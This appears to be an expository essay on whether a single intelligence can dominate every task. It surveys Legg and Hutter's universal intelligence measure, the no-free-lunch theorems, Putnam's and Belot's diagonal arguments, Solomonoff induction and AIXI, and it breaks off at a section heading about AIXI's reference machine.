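# Can one intelligence be best at everything? General problem-solvers, characteristic weaknesses and comparative advantage

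## What it would mean to be best at every kind of thinking

A chess engine, a bat and a person can each do something the other two cannot: the engine can beat every human player at chess, the bat can catch moths in the dark by listening for the echoes of its own calls, and the person can arrive in a strange town and find the city hall. Could a single intelligence do all of this at least as well as any rival, or does every mind have weak spots that come from how it is made? Computer scientists, biologists, psychologists, philosophers and economists have worked on versions of this question, and much of their disagreement comes from what each takes "everything" to include.

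The plainest vocabulary for this question comes from computer science. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes an agent that sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with in this way. A task is an environment with a goal, and because the reward already expresses the goal, a full description of the environment specifies the task.

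One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. Each round the player guesses whether the toss will show no heads, one or two, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best rule is to guess one every time, which wins half the rounds. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, the same rule wins only 18 per cent of rounds, while guessing two every time wins 81 per cent. Neither rule is better in both games. A player who keeps count and switches when the coins look biased will do well in either game, but slightly worse in the early rounds than someone who happened to start with the right rule.

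One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task in a stated set and better on at least one. A system that nothing else in the comparison dominates is Pareto optimal. To be best at everything is to dominate every rival, which asks for much more than a high average, as some made-up scores out of 100 show:

| System | Chess | Hunting by echo | Finding an address in a strange town | Average |
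|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Bat | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33 |
| Person | 50 | 5 | 95 | 50 |

The person has the highest average but dominates neither the engine nor the bat, and all three are Pareto optimal. An older engine that scored 80, 0 and 0 would not be, since the newer engine matches or beats it on every task. Averages also depend on how the tasks are weighted. If chess counts for 80 per cent of the total and the other two tasks for 10 per cent each, the engine scores 80, the person still scores 50 and the bat scores 10. Dominance does not depend on the weights, so a system that dominates another has the higher average under any weighting in which every task counts. Conversely, if a system is worse at even one task, putting nearly all the weight on that task gives it the lower average.

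Legg and Hutter imagine a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action nine times in ten and acts at random otherwise. Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, would be expected to beat it at chess. But the learner scores higher on their measure of intelligence, which covers a vast range of environments, because Deep Blue can do nothing outside chess.

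Legg and Hutter call Deep Blue's narrowness a characteristic weakness of specialised AI systems. More exactly, a characteristic weakness is a kind of task on which a system fails because of how it was built, trained or evolved, while some rival succeeds. They remark that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov, the world champion who played Deep Blue, would still be formidable, whereas the machine would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. Deep Blue would fail because of its design, and Kasparov would still play well, so the example meets both conditions. A problem that defeats every system is not a characteristic weakness of any of them, because it gives none of them an advantage.

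General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, as a matter of degree. Universal intelligence is the ability to do well in every computable environment, meaning every one that a computer program could in principle simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. Legg and Hutter's informal definition, which speaks of goals in "a wide range of environments", is close to the general notion, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts it among the nearest things to a consensus on how to define intelligence across humans and other agents. Their formula measures the universal one. (Whether people have either was the subject of a public quarrel in December 2025 between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis.)

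Economists say a producer has an absolute advantage in something if it makes more of it per hour than a rival, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other output than the rival to make it. A system that beat every rival at every task would hold every absolute advantage, but a rival could still have a comparative advantage in some task. How such a system would affect wages and work is therefore a separate question from whether it is best at everything.

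### Two senses of "cognitive niche"

The phrase "cognitive niche" was first applied to one species, humans. *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling* (Tooby and DeVore, 1987) starts from the fact that nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defences against being eaten. Those defences are genetic, so they are fixed within an organism's lifetime. Humans get round them with what Tooby and DeVore call "surprise" attacks, sequences of actions improvised from a cause-and-effect model of the situation. Language lets people exchange these models, which makes knowledge easier to acquire.

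Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, took up the idea and gave cooperation as much weight as reasoning. He quotes an account of Yanomamö hunters after an armadillo. They light a slow-burning crust from old termite nests at the mouth of the burrow, find the other exits by the smoke that rises from them and seal those with dirt. After digging several holes without success, one man pushes a knotted vine down the burrow and twirls it while the others listen at the ground for the knot, and they dig where they hear it. As Pinker points out, this niche is the opportunity that any environment offers to a creature able to model its causes and effects, whereas biologists often define a niche by temperature, altitude or the neighbouring species.

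In the looser sense, which suits comparisons between minds better, a niche is a family of tasks and circumstances in which some way of thinking is useful. There are many such niches. Echolocation is useful for hunting flying insects at night, but not for reading. Searching through millions of positions is useful where the rules are fixed and a program can list the legal moves.

In the original paper on the niche, Tooby and DeVore suggest that specialists are not always safe from a generalist. They conjecture that hominids split two to three million years ago into several specialists, some perhaps living on meat and others on roots and tubers, and that the split ended when one branch's general solution "proved superior to the specialists". The contest was over food and habitat, so the winners only had to be good enough at enough things, without outdoing a bat at echolocation.

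### Where weaknesses come from

Some weaknesses follow from mathematics. Legg and Hutter calculate that an agent that values a reward one step later at 95 per cent of the same reward now will not plan more than about 20 steps ahead (one divided by one minus 0.95). They also find that every finite planning horizon is too short for some task. Five steps are enough for noughts and crosses but too few for chess. A more patient agent with a finite horizon will still fail at some tasks where a rival that looks further ahead can succeed.

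Limited resources are another reason to doubt that one system could be best at everything. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none left for any of them, so one that concentrates on a finite set should do better on those tasks. This argument doesn't apply to a finite list, however long, because each task can still have a share. They also grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have structure in common. They still expect a trade-off, in which one AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a protein-folding specialist at proteins unless it develops specialised parts of its own. This exception is large, because a system made of specialists still counts, from the outside, as a single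 system.

Animals face the same kind of trade-off. According to Pinker, a large brain uses energy, requires a pelvis that can pass a big-headed baby, and increases the risk of injury from birth and falls. A species evolves one only where the benefits of cleverness outweigh these drawbacks.

Other weaknesses are accidents of training or evolution, required by neither mathematics nor the budget. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, explain how evolution produces them. When a species predictably faces the same problem for long enough, natural selection favours a ready-made solution to that problem alone. An animal that stores food, for example, may evolve an excellent spatial memory without becoming any cleverer in other ways. Their example of the drawback is a digging wasp that measures a hole before placing a larva and its prey inside. If the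 wasp is interrupted at any point, it has to start again from the beginning.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people have similar quirks: they learn language easily but struggle to reason about abstract propositions, and their working memory is tiny.

More training may fix a weakness that arose by accident, and more resources may ease one caused by a shortage, but a provable limit remains as long as the proof's assumptions hold. A single failure is seldom enough to tell which kind of weakness caused it. For example, humans' small working memory could be a leftover of evolution or a way of using less brain tissue, and the resulting failures would look the same.

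### Four readings of the question

Taken literally, "everything" means every possible task, or at least every computable environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that over this set every policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the proof as the construction of "buddy environments", which reward one policy and punish the others. In outline, suppose that a rival does at least as well as your policy everywhere and better somewhere. At some point the two must choose differently. One can then build an environment that leads both of them to that point, then gives full reward for ever to whichever makes your policy's choice and nothing to the other. The rival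 does worse there, so it does not dominate your policy. The proof is sound, but the result does not separate good policies from bad ones, since even a policy of pressing the same button for ever is Pareto optimal.

People who ask whether a machine could outdo them usually mean at every task people care about, not in such environments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of artificial general intelligence by scope: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. Once someone fixes such a list, the buddy construction no longer applies, and the answer depends on the evidence and on the list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that nobody can sort and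 weight all goals and environments without being arbitrary. The objection about weights applies to averages but not to dominance, for the reason the table showed. The objection about sorting does apply to dominance, because "board games" could be one entry or several hundred, and each finer division gives a rival another chance to do better on some entry.

A stricter comparison gives both sides the same amount of energy, computing time or training data. Specialists look strongest here. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a study of an idealised agent prepared for any computable environment, notes that a policy tailored to one environment outperforms that agent there and probably does worse in others. The idealised agent has unlimited computing power. When resources are limited, the specialist's advantage ought to grow, because it uses none of them on environments it will never meet. But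 it is hard to decide which resources to count. A person's total might include only one afternoon's thinking, or twenty years of schooling as well, or the evolution of the brain. A chess engine's might include only the electricity for one game, or all the computation that went into building it. Which side wins could depend on what is counted.

On the last reading, an opponent chooses the task, usually after studying the system. Researchers do this to image classifiers, programs that label pictures, by altering a photograph in ways no person would notice so that the program mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such bizarre mistakes do not show a lack of general intelligence, since optical illusions fool people and nobody concludes that people are stupid. That seems right for general intelligence, which comes in degrees, but a system is no longer dominant if it fails a single task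 at which a rival succeeds. Whether the opponent can find such a task depends on how freely they may search. An opponent who can pick any computable environment can always use the buddy construction to find one where the system loses, while an opponent limited to legal chess positions might search for years and find nothing.

One intelligence could therefore be best at everything in one sense and not in another. Suppose a program outscored every person on a long, agreed list of tasks that people care about. It might still need a small power station, and do worse than a schoolteacher if limited to the energy a schoolteacher uses. A patient opponent might find a chess position that the program misjudges and a club player does not. There would also be some computable environment in which the schoolteacher gets a higher reward, because one always exists. None of this would help anyone whose job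 was on the list, so the theorem about every possible task does not refute a forecast about work. Conversely, a small program might beat a large one at every task when both get the same computing time, but lose at every task in practice because the large one gets a thousand times as much.

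## Proofs that no method of learning wins on every problem

Anyone who learns from examples must draw conclusions that the examples alone do not settle. A child who has met three friendly dogs, for instance, must decide what to expect of a fourth. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Mathematicians and philosophers have proved in several ways that no inductive bias suits every problem. The proofs make different assumptions about which problems count and what it means to do well, so some are more relevant than others to whether one intelligence can be best at everything.

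### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose that three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, grow in a wood, and that a learner knows only that A is edible. That leaves four possibilities for B and C. If all four are equally likely, three guessers would get this many of the two unknown mushrooms right:

| The truth about B and C | Guess: both edible, like A | Guess: both poisonous | Guess: B edible, C poisonous |
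|---|---|---|---|
| Both edible | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B edible, C poisonous | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B poisonous, C edible | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both poisonous | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every guesser averages one correct guess out of two. A more elaborate method would do no better, because it must also produce one of the four possible pairs of guesses, and the pair missing from the table also averages one correct guess.

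David Wolpert proved a general theorem of this kind in 1996, two years after Cullen Schaffer published a similar one. If one averages over every possible way of labelling the inputs a learner has not seen, every learning method gets half of its yes-or-no guesses right. The theorem counts only guesses about unseen inputs, since otherwise a method that remembered its examples would beat one that forgot them. It also assumes that all mistakes count equally and that every possible labelling carries equal weight. Most of the later argument is about the assumption that labellings carry equal weight.

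All the methods have the same distribution of scores, as well as the same average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which somebody predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

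Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". In cross-validation, for example, researchers hold back part of their data and choose whichever method does best on it. By his theorem, this has no advantage on average over "anti-cross-validation", which means choosing whichever method does worst.

In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready proved a companion theorem about search, where an algorithm tries candidates one after another to find one with a high score. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), the theorem shows that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible ways of assigning the scores. Wolpert's retrospective *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares the rule that only unseen inputs count with the search theorem's rule that an algorithm never tries the same candidate twice.

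A game with three doors shows when all search methods tie. If a prize is equally likely to be behind any of them, every order of opening finds it after two doors on average. If it is equally likely to be behind either of the first two and never behind the third, opening those two first takes 1.5 doors on average, and opening the third first takes 2.5. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all search algorithms tie on a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces a problem in the set. The first version of the game meets this condition, but the second doesn't, because moving the prize to the third door gives a problem outside the set. Igel and Toussaint add that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems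 in the continuum* reports that the theorem also fails for functions on the real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases.

These theorems apply to specialised methods as much as to general ones. Yet people often cite them as a reason to build a separate method for each kind of problem, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. Even a spam filter that experts have spent years refining gets only half its guesses right, averaged over all possible labellings of unseen emails. If that average described our world, the experts' work would have been wasted, and if it does not, the theorems give no reason to prefer the filter to a general method. Wolpert wrote in the 1996 paper that he was not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in practice.

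Under a weaker theorem, which involves no averaging, every learner does badly on some task that another learner does well on. In the textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, the learner sees at most half of the possible inputs. Its expected error on the chosen task is above a quarter, and the rival's is zero. The rival can be a program that ignores the data and always gives the same labels, which happen to be right for this task. Although such a rival learns nothing, losing to it on one task is enough to show that the learner does not dominate all others.

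### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a proof that explicitly specifies a task on which a learning method fails. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam was targeting the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce learning from experience to a system of logic. Putnam thought Carnap was aiming for a universal learning machine, and he argued that no such machine is possible.

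The argument is easiest to follow in the form used in Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A predictor is a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and always guesses the next bit. It gets every bit wrong if each bit is set to the opposite of its guess. One simple predictor, the repeater, guesses that the last bit will repeat, and guesses 0 when it has seen nothing.

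| Step | Bits so far | Repeater's prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The repeater gets every bit of the sequence 10101... wrong, though a child could continue the pattern. The sequence is also computable, because a program can generate it by running the repeater and flipping each prediction. The same method produces a sequence that defeats any given predictor at every bit, however clever the predictor is and however much time, memory and data it has.

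Predictors that use randomness have the same problem. A program can simulate such a predictor enough times to estimate which bit it is less likely to guess, and output that bit next. The predictor will then be right no more than about half the time.

### How complex a good predictor must be

Legg used the flipping recipe to prove a result about the complexity of predictors. A sequence's complexity, in his sense, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A million 1s in a row have very low complexity, whereas a million coin tosses usually need a program about a million bits long. A predictor's complexity is likewise the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A predictor learns a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on.

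His theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of about *n* or more. Every predictor has a contrary sequence, which contradicts its prediction at every step. The predictor cannot learn this sequence, so if it learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, its contrary sequence must be more complex than *n*. But a program can generate the contrary sequence by running the predictor and flipping its answers, which takes only a few extra lines. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least close to *n*. If the extra lines took 500 bits, a predictor that learned every sequence of complexity up to a million bits would need at least 999,500 bits.

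The theorem allows a small predictor to learn some very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, even if it begins with the results of a million coin tosses. The difficulty is in learning all the sequences up to a given complexity.

A predictor that meets this demand exists, and it need not be much larger than *n* bits. It runs every program of up to *n* bits in parallel and predicts the same next bit as one whose output has matched the sequence so far. Some of these programs stall and never produce another bit, and the predictor cannot tell a stalled program from a slow one. Legg therefore builds in the number of programs that never stall. Once that many have produced their next bit, the predictor can stop waiting for the others. Storing this number takes about *n* bits, which accounts for the predictor's size.

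This shows that for any fixed limit, some method can learn to predict every sequence up to that limit, but nobody has a general way to build it. No program can work out the count for every *n*, because a short program that did so would give short predictors for every *n*, which the theorem rules out. The predictor cannot learn the count by watching the sequence either. Legg adds that beyond a moderate complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors.

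His result also holds for measures that include computing time or memory, provided that flipping a bit takes little of either. The computer's speed therefore doesn't affect the argument.

### Evil twins and better methods without a best

The philosopher Gordon Belot compares methods of prediction in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) and finds two patterns, which he calls "evil twin" and "better-but-no-best".

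A predictor's evil twin always predicts the opposite. The repeater's twin, the alternator, starts by guessing 1 and then expects each bit to differ from the last. The alternator gets 10101... entirely right. Its own contrary sequence is 00000..., which the repeater gets entirely right. No sequence can be learned by both a predictor and its twin, because whenever one is right the other is wrong. However, both can fail to learn the same sequence. On 11001100..., the repeater and the alternator are each wrong about half the time.

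The other pattern appears when we combine the two programs. A third program, the switcher, starts as the repeater and switches between the repeater and the alternator after every mistake. If the sequence settles into either repeating one bit or alternating, the switcher is soon using the program that predicts it correctly, and never switches again. The switcher therefore learns everything that either program learns, and is strictly better than both by this standard.

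But the switcher has a contrary sequence too, 11001100 and so on. Adding a rule for that pattern would give a better predictor, which would have a contrary sequence of its own. Belot proves that every computable predictor can be improved in this way. He quotes Putnam's conclusion that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

Both patterns hold at once when the task is to predict the next bit. Things are different when the bits come from a chance process and the task is to forecast probabilities. Every forecaster still has an evil twin, which gives a 1 a probability of 0.1 whenever the forecaster gives it at least 0.5, and 0.9 otherwise. The two forecasts always differ by at least 0.4, so they cannot both approach the true probability.

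Whether every forecaster can be improved on depends on the standard of success. If a forecaster must eventually give nearly correct probabilities for every question about the sequence, including questions about its infinite future, mixing it with other forecasters produces a better one. If it only has to get the next bit's probability right, mixing can make a successful forecaster fail, and Belot proves only the evil-twin result for this standard.

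In all these problems a method fails far more often than it succeeds. The sequences that a predictor learns can be put in a numbered list, while the ones it fails on are too numerous to list. Allowing the predictor endless mistakes, as long as their share shrinks towards zero, does not help much. Belot illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns adding strings of bits to a growing sequence, one trying to make the predictor succeed and the other trying to make it fail. The player who wants it to fail can always win by adding, on each turn, a block of bits that the predictor gets wrong, long enough to bring its mistakes up to half of its predictions so far.

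Most of these sequences defeat every computer program, because all possible programs can be put in a numbered list, but there are too many sequences to list this way. Failing on them is not a characteristic weakness, since no rival machine does better. The alternating sequence is better evidence of such a weakness, because it defeats the repeater but not the alternator.

### Why no policy is beaten although every learner can be

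Putnam concluded that for every learning machine there is another that learns everything the first one learns and more. This seems to contradict Leike and Hutter's theorem that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments.

The two results use different standards of success. Putnam and Belot ask whether a predictor is eventually always right, and forgive any finite number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter count the reward from the first step. On a sequence of all 1s, the repeater makes one mistake, guessing 0 at the start. The switcher makes the same mistake, changes to the alternator, makes another and changes back. Both learn the sequence, so they tie on it by Putnam's standard, and the switcher is better overall because it also learns sequences that the repeater doesn't. If we count mistakes, the repeater does better on this sequence, so the switcher no longer dominates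 the repeater.

Something similar happens with any two predictors that ever disagree. If, for example, the sequence follows the repeater's guesses from their first disagreement onward, the repeater makes no more mistakes and the other predictor makes at least one. In Leike and Hutter's buddy environments, that single difference can matter much more, because one choice may lead to full reward for ever and the other to none.

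The environment in their construction only has to store the events up to the point of disagreement and the one action it will reward. The theorem therefore holds over much smaller sets than all computable environments, including the set of environments with finitely many states.

Which standard is more sensible depends on how harmful early mistakes are. A weather forecaster can recover from a bad first week, but someone learning which mushrooms are poisonous by eating them could die from one mistake.

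### The reply from simplicity

Critics of the no-free-lunch theorems have mostly attacked the equal weights. Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, wrote in 1995 that equal weights define a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". In the mushroom example, assuming that all four possibilities remain equally likely already means that knowing about A tells us nothing about B and C. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, on equal weights, somebody who has seen a blue sky every day for a thousand years should think it just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow.

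Wolpert defended equal weights by pointing out that as many weightings of the problems favour method X over method Y as the reverse. He therefore thought that anyone who relied on a particular method had to show that the real weighting favoured it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this repeats the assumption one level up, because it gives equal weight to all the weightings. They put the burden of proof on Wolpert, and I think they are right that he needed an argument for equal weights and did not supply one. The weaker theorem, that every learner fails on some task where another succeeds, is unaffected because it uses no weights.

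Lattimore and Hutter propose giving simpler problems more weight, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest program. They prove that some method then does better than chance. The method in their proof simply guesses 1 for the remaining labels if every label seen so far is a 1. This works because the rule "everything is a 1" is so simple that it keeps a noticeable weight however many inputs there are. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" because the advantage could be tiny. They also note that all methods still tie under some unequal weights.

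A stronger result applies to a learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples. When the examples are a small random share of a large set, its error rate on the rest is at most about twice the number of bits needed to describe the true rule, divided by the number of examples. For a 1,000-bit rule and a million examples out of a hundred million cases, the error rate is at most about 0.2 per cent.

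The examples must be well spread, though. Lattimore and Hutter imagine the sixteen four-digit strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled with its first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. Also, no program can always find the simplest rule, so real systems can only approximate a learner that does, for instance with compression software.

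None of this shows that real-world problems tend to be simple. Goldblum and colleagues looked for evidence by training neural networks on tables of data and on two standard collections of labelled pictures, then using the networks to store the labels in fewer bits. Random labels would hardly ever compress, since at most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. The labels for most of the tables and both picture collections compressed far more than chance would explain. They also turned tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images and fed them to networks designed for pictures. The networks still learned, although the images had no visual structure.

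Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can serve many fields. They also find that a program can choose among many methods by cross-validation with little loss of accuracy, so a person does not have to choose. Their data are a biased sample of all possible problems, because researchers seldom collect data in which they expect to find no pattern. That bias matters less if the question is about tasks people care about, since people seldom care about tasks without patterns.

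Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a different reply, which does not rely on simplicity. Many standard methods need the user to supply both data and a list of candidate rules (a "model"), and are guaranteed to do about as well as the list allows. By this standard, cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation, whatever the world is like. The user supplies the inductive bias by choosing the list. This is a good defence of ordinary statistical practice, but it gives less support to the idea of a single best intelligence. A machine that had to choose its own list from the data alone would, as a whole, again be a rule for getting from data to conclusions, so the weaker theorem would apply to it.

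Preferring simpler hypotheses does not produce a universal winner either. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that gives simpler hypotheses more weight, was meant to be a universal predictor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that a generalised form of Putnam's argument shows that it is not one, and questions whether it provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, there is a language in which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on the simplicity-weighted measure of intelligence.

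### Which readings the proofs settle

If "everything" means every possible task, the proofs show that no learner dominates every rival. The same is true under different standards of success. By Leike and Hutter's standard, no policy dominates any other, and by Putnam's, for every learner there is a better one.

The proofs don't settle whether one system could be best at every task people care about. They show that every system fails on some sequence, but that sequence may be one nobody ever encounters. Legg's theorem suggests that this becomes more likely as systems improve. The repeater's contrary sequence is one of the simplest patterns, but a predictor that learned every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits would have a contrary sequence more complex than that. It might still fail on everyday tasks for reasons the proofs don't cover, such as poor training.

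If every sequence counts as a task, no predictor wins on all of them, even when all predictors have equal resources. The alternator does the same work as the repeater and then flips the prediction. Any predictor has a twin like this, which uses almost exactly the same resources and beats it on some sequence. We cannot infer from this which system wins on a shorter list of tasks with the same energy or computing time. Legg's result helps with that comparison only by setting a minimum size for a system that must learn every sequence up to some complexity.

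An opponent can use the flipping recipe if they have a copy of the system, enough computing power to run it and the freedom to set any sequence. Without a copy or enough computing power, the opponent knows that a losing sequence exists but may not be able to produce it. The recipe doesn't help an opponent who must choose a legal chess position, because the rules of chess determine the best move and the opponent can't change it.

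## Designs for a universal problem-solver and what they guarantee

The earliest well-known program meant for problems of every kind was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s. It used means-ends analysis, in which it compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked up an action that reduced that kind of difference. If the action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal, and the procedure started again.

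Take a puzzle in which a monkey wants some bananas that hang out of reach, and there is a box in the corner of the room. Whoever sets the puzzle gives the program a table like this:

| Action | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | The monkey's place | Monkey on the floor |
| Push the box | The box's place | Monkey on the floor beside the box |
| Climb the box | The monkey's height | Monkey beside the box |
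| Take the bananas | Who has the bananas | Monkey on the box, box under the bananas |

Only the last action gives the monkey the bananas, and two of its requirements are not met: the box is in the wrong place and the monkey is on the floor. The program has a ranking of differences from hard to easy, and the box's place ranks above the monkey's height, so the program deals with the box first. To push the box the monkey must be beside it, so the monkey walks to the box, pushes it under the bananas, climbs up and takes them. Without the ranking, the program might have the monkey climb the box at once, and then the monkey would have to climb down to push it.

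By 1969, George Ernst and Newell had adapted the program to eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of discs between pegs), integration in calculus, proofs in logic and parsing sentences. For each task, somebody had to write down the objects, the actions, the differences and usually the ranking. In the monkey's case, the person who noticed that the monkey could stand on a box had already done most of the thinking. The program could not discover that a stick would also work, and it could not start on a problem like running a shop, for which nobody had written the table.

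More computing power would not have removed this obstacle. Marcus Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because those problems are hard even to define precisely. Later designers therefore tried to remove the need for a person to write the table.

### Solomonoff induction

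In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict the next bit of a sequence without choosing a list of candidate rules, because the list contains every program. Each program that fits the bits seen so far has a say in the prediction, and shorter programs have more say. A program of 20 bits gets a weight of 2⁻²⁰, which is also the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The total weight behind a string of bits *b* is

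λ_U(*b*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ))

U is the reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs the programs. The sum covers every program ρ that makes U print a string beginning with *b*, except those that only add unused bits to a shorter such program, and ℓ(ρ) is the length of ρ in bits. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the weight of *b* followed by 1, divided by the weight of *b*.

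Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses the example of a string of ten 0s. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two programs fit it, a 20-bit one that prints 0s for ever and a 30-bit one that prints ten 0s and then 1s for ever. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the probability of another 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent.

If a 20-bit program generates the sequence, the mixture gives the whole sequence so far a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, however long it gets. Each time the mixture gives the actual next bit a probability of a half or less, the probability of the whole sequence falls by at least half. This can happen at most 20 times, so the mixture is guaranteed to make at most 20 wrong predictions, even on an endless sequence.

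The choice of reference machine affects these numbers. In another programming language, the program for ten 0s and then 1s might be 20 bits long and the program for endless 0s 30 bits long. The mixture would then give a probability of 99.9 per cent that the next bit is a 1. If the 0s continued, it could make up to 30 mistakes instead of 20, but this limit would still not grow with the length of the sequence. Defenders of the method reply that predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate.

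The other difficulty is that no program can carry out the calculation, because, as with Legg's predictor, it would need to know which programs stall. The defenders reply that a computer can approximate the method. Neth argues that this reply conflicts with their appeal to convergence, since computable approximations do not always converge with one another. Anyone who relies on convergence therefore needs the version that no computer can run.

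Sterkenburg's case against the method rests on Putnam's proof that a universal method can't both eventually predict every computable pattern and be computable itself. Solomonoff's theory tries to get round this by including the programs that stall, because a computer can then produce estimates of any string's weight that rise towards the true value. But a prediction is one weight divided by another, and the ratio can go up or down as both estimates rise, so someone who stops the calculation can't tell how far off the prediction is. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and like every other computable predictor it fails on some computable sequence.

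Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory is useful as an ideal to approach. For any computable method, someone could pick a reference machine on which that method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method. He thinks researchers would do better to work out which inductive biases their methods have and where those biases are appropriate. This criticism doesn't refute the limit of 20 mistakes, but no predictor anyone can build is guaranteed to stay within it on every sequence.

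### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

Hutter's AIXI applies the same mixture to an agent that acts. At each step it considers every computable environment consistent with its history so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and calculates each possible policy's average future reward. It takes the first action of the best policy, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats the calculation. The designer doesn't have to describe the problem in advance, but does have to arrange for the right behaviour to bring reward.

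Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses the same weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the score of a policy π, summed over every computable environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ on the reference machine, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and so weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A policy that earned 0.9 in the simpler one and nothing in the other would score 0.1125. A policy that earned 0.5 in the simpler one and the full reward in the other would score about 0.094. The first policy would count as more intelligent, although it fails completely in one environment.

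AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, provided that the measure and the agent use the same reference machine. Hutter calls it "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". But having the highest weighted average across environments does not mean that it does best in every one.

AIXI cannot run on any computer, for the same reason as Solomonoff induction. Hutter also describes a version limited to programs of at most *l* bits, each run for at most *t* steps. He proves that it is superior, in a sense he defines, to any other agent within those limits. But its computing time is on the order of *t* × 2^*l*. For programs of only 100 bits, about the size of a twelve-letter word stored as plain text, 2^*l* is roughly 10³⁰. A computer that could test a billion billion programs a second would take about 40,000 years to test them all. The guarantee compares the agent with others that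 use far less computation than it does, so it has little bearing on how the agent would perform against others with equal resources.

### How a badly chosen machine can trap AIXI

A predictor with a poorly chosen reference machine makes a fixed number of extra mistakes, but Leike and Hutter showed that a poor choice can harm AIXI's performance forever.

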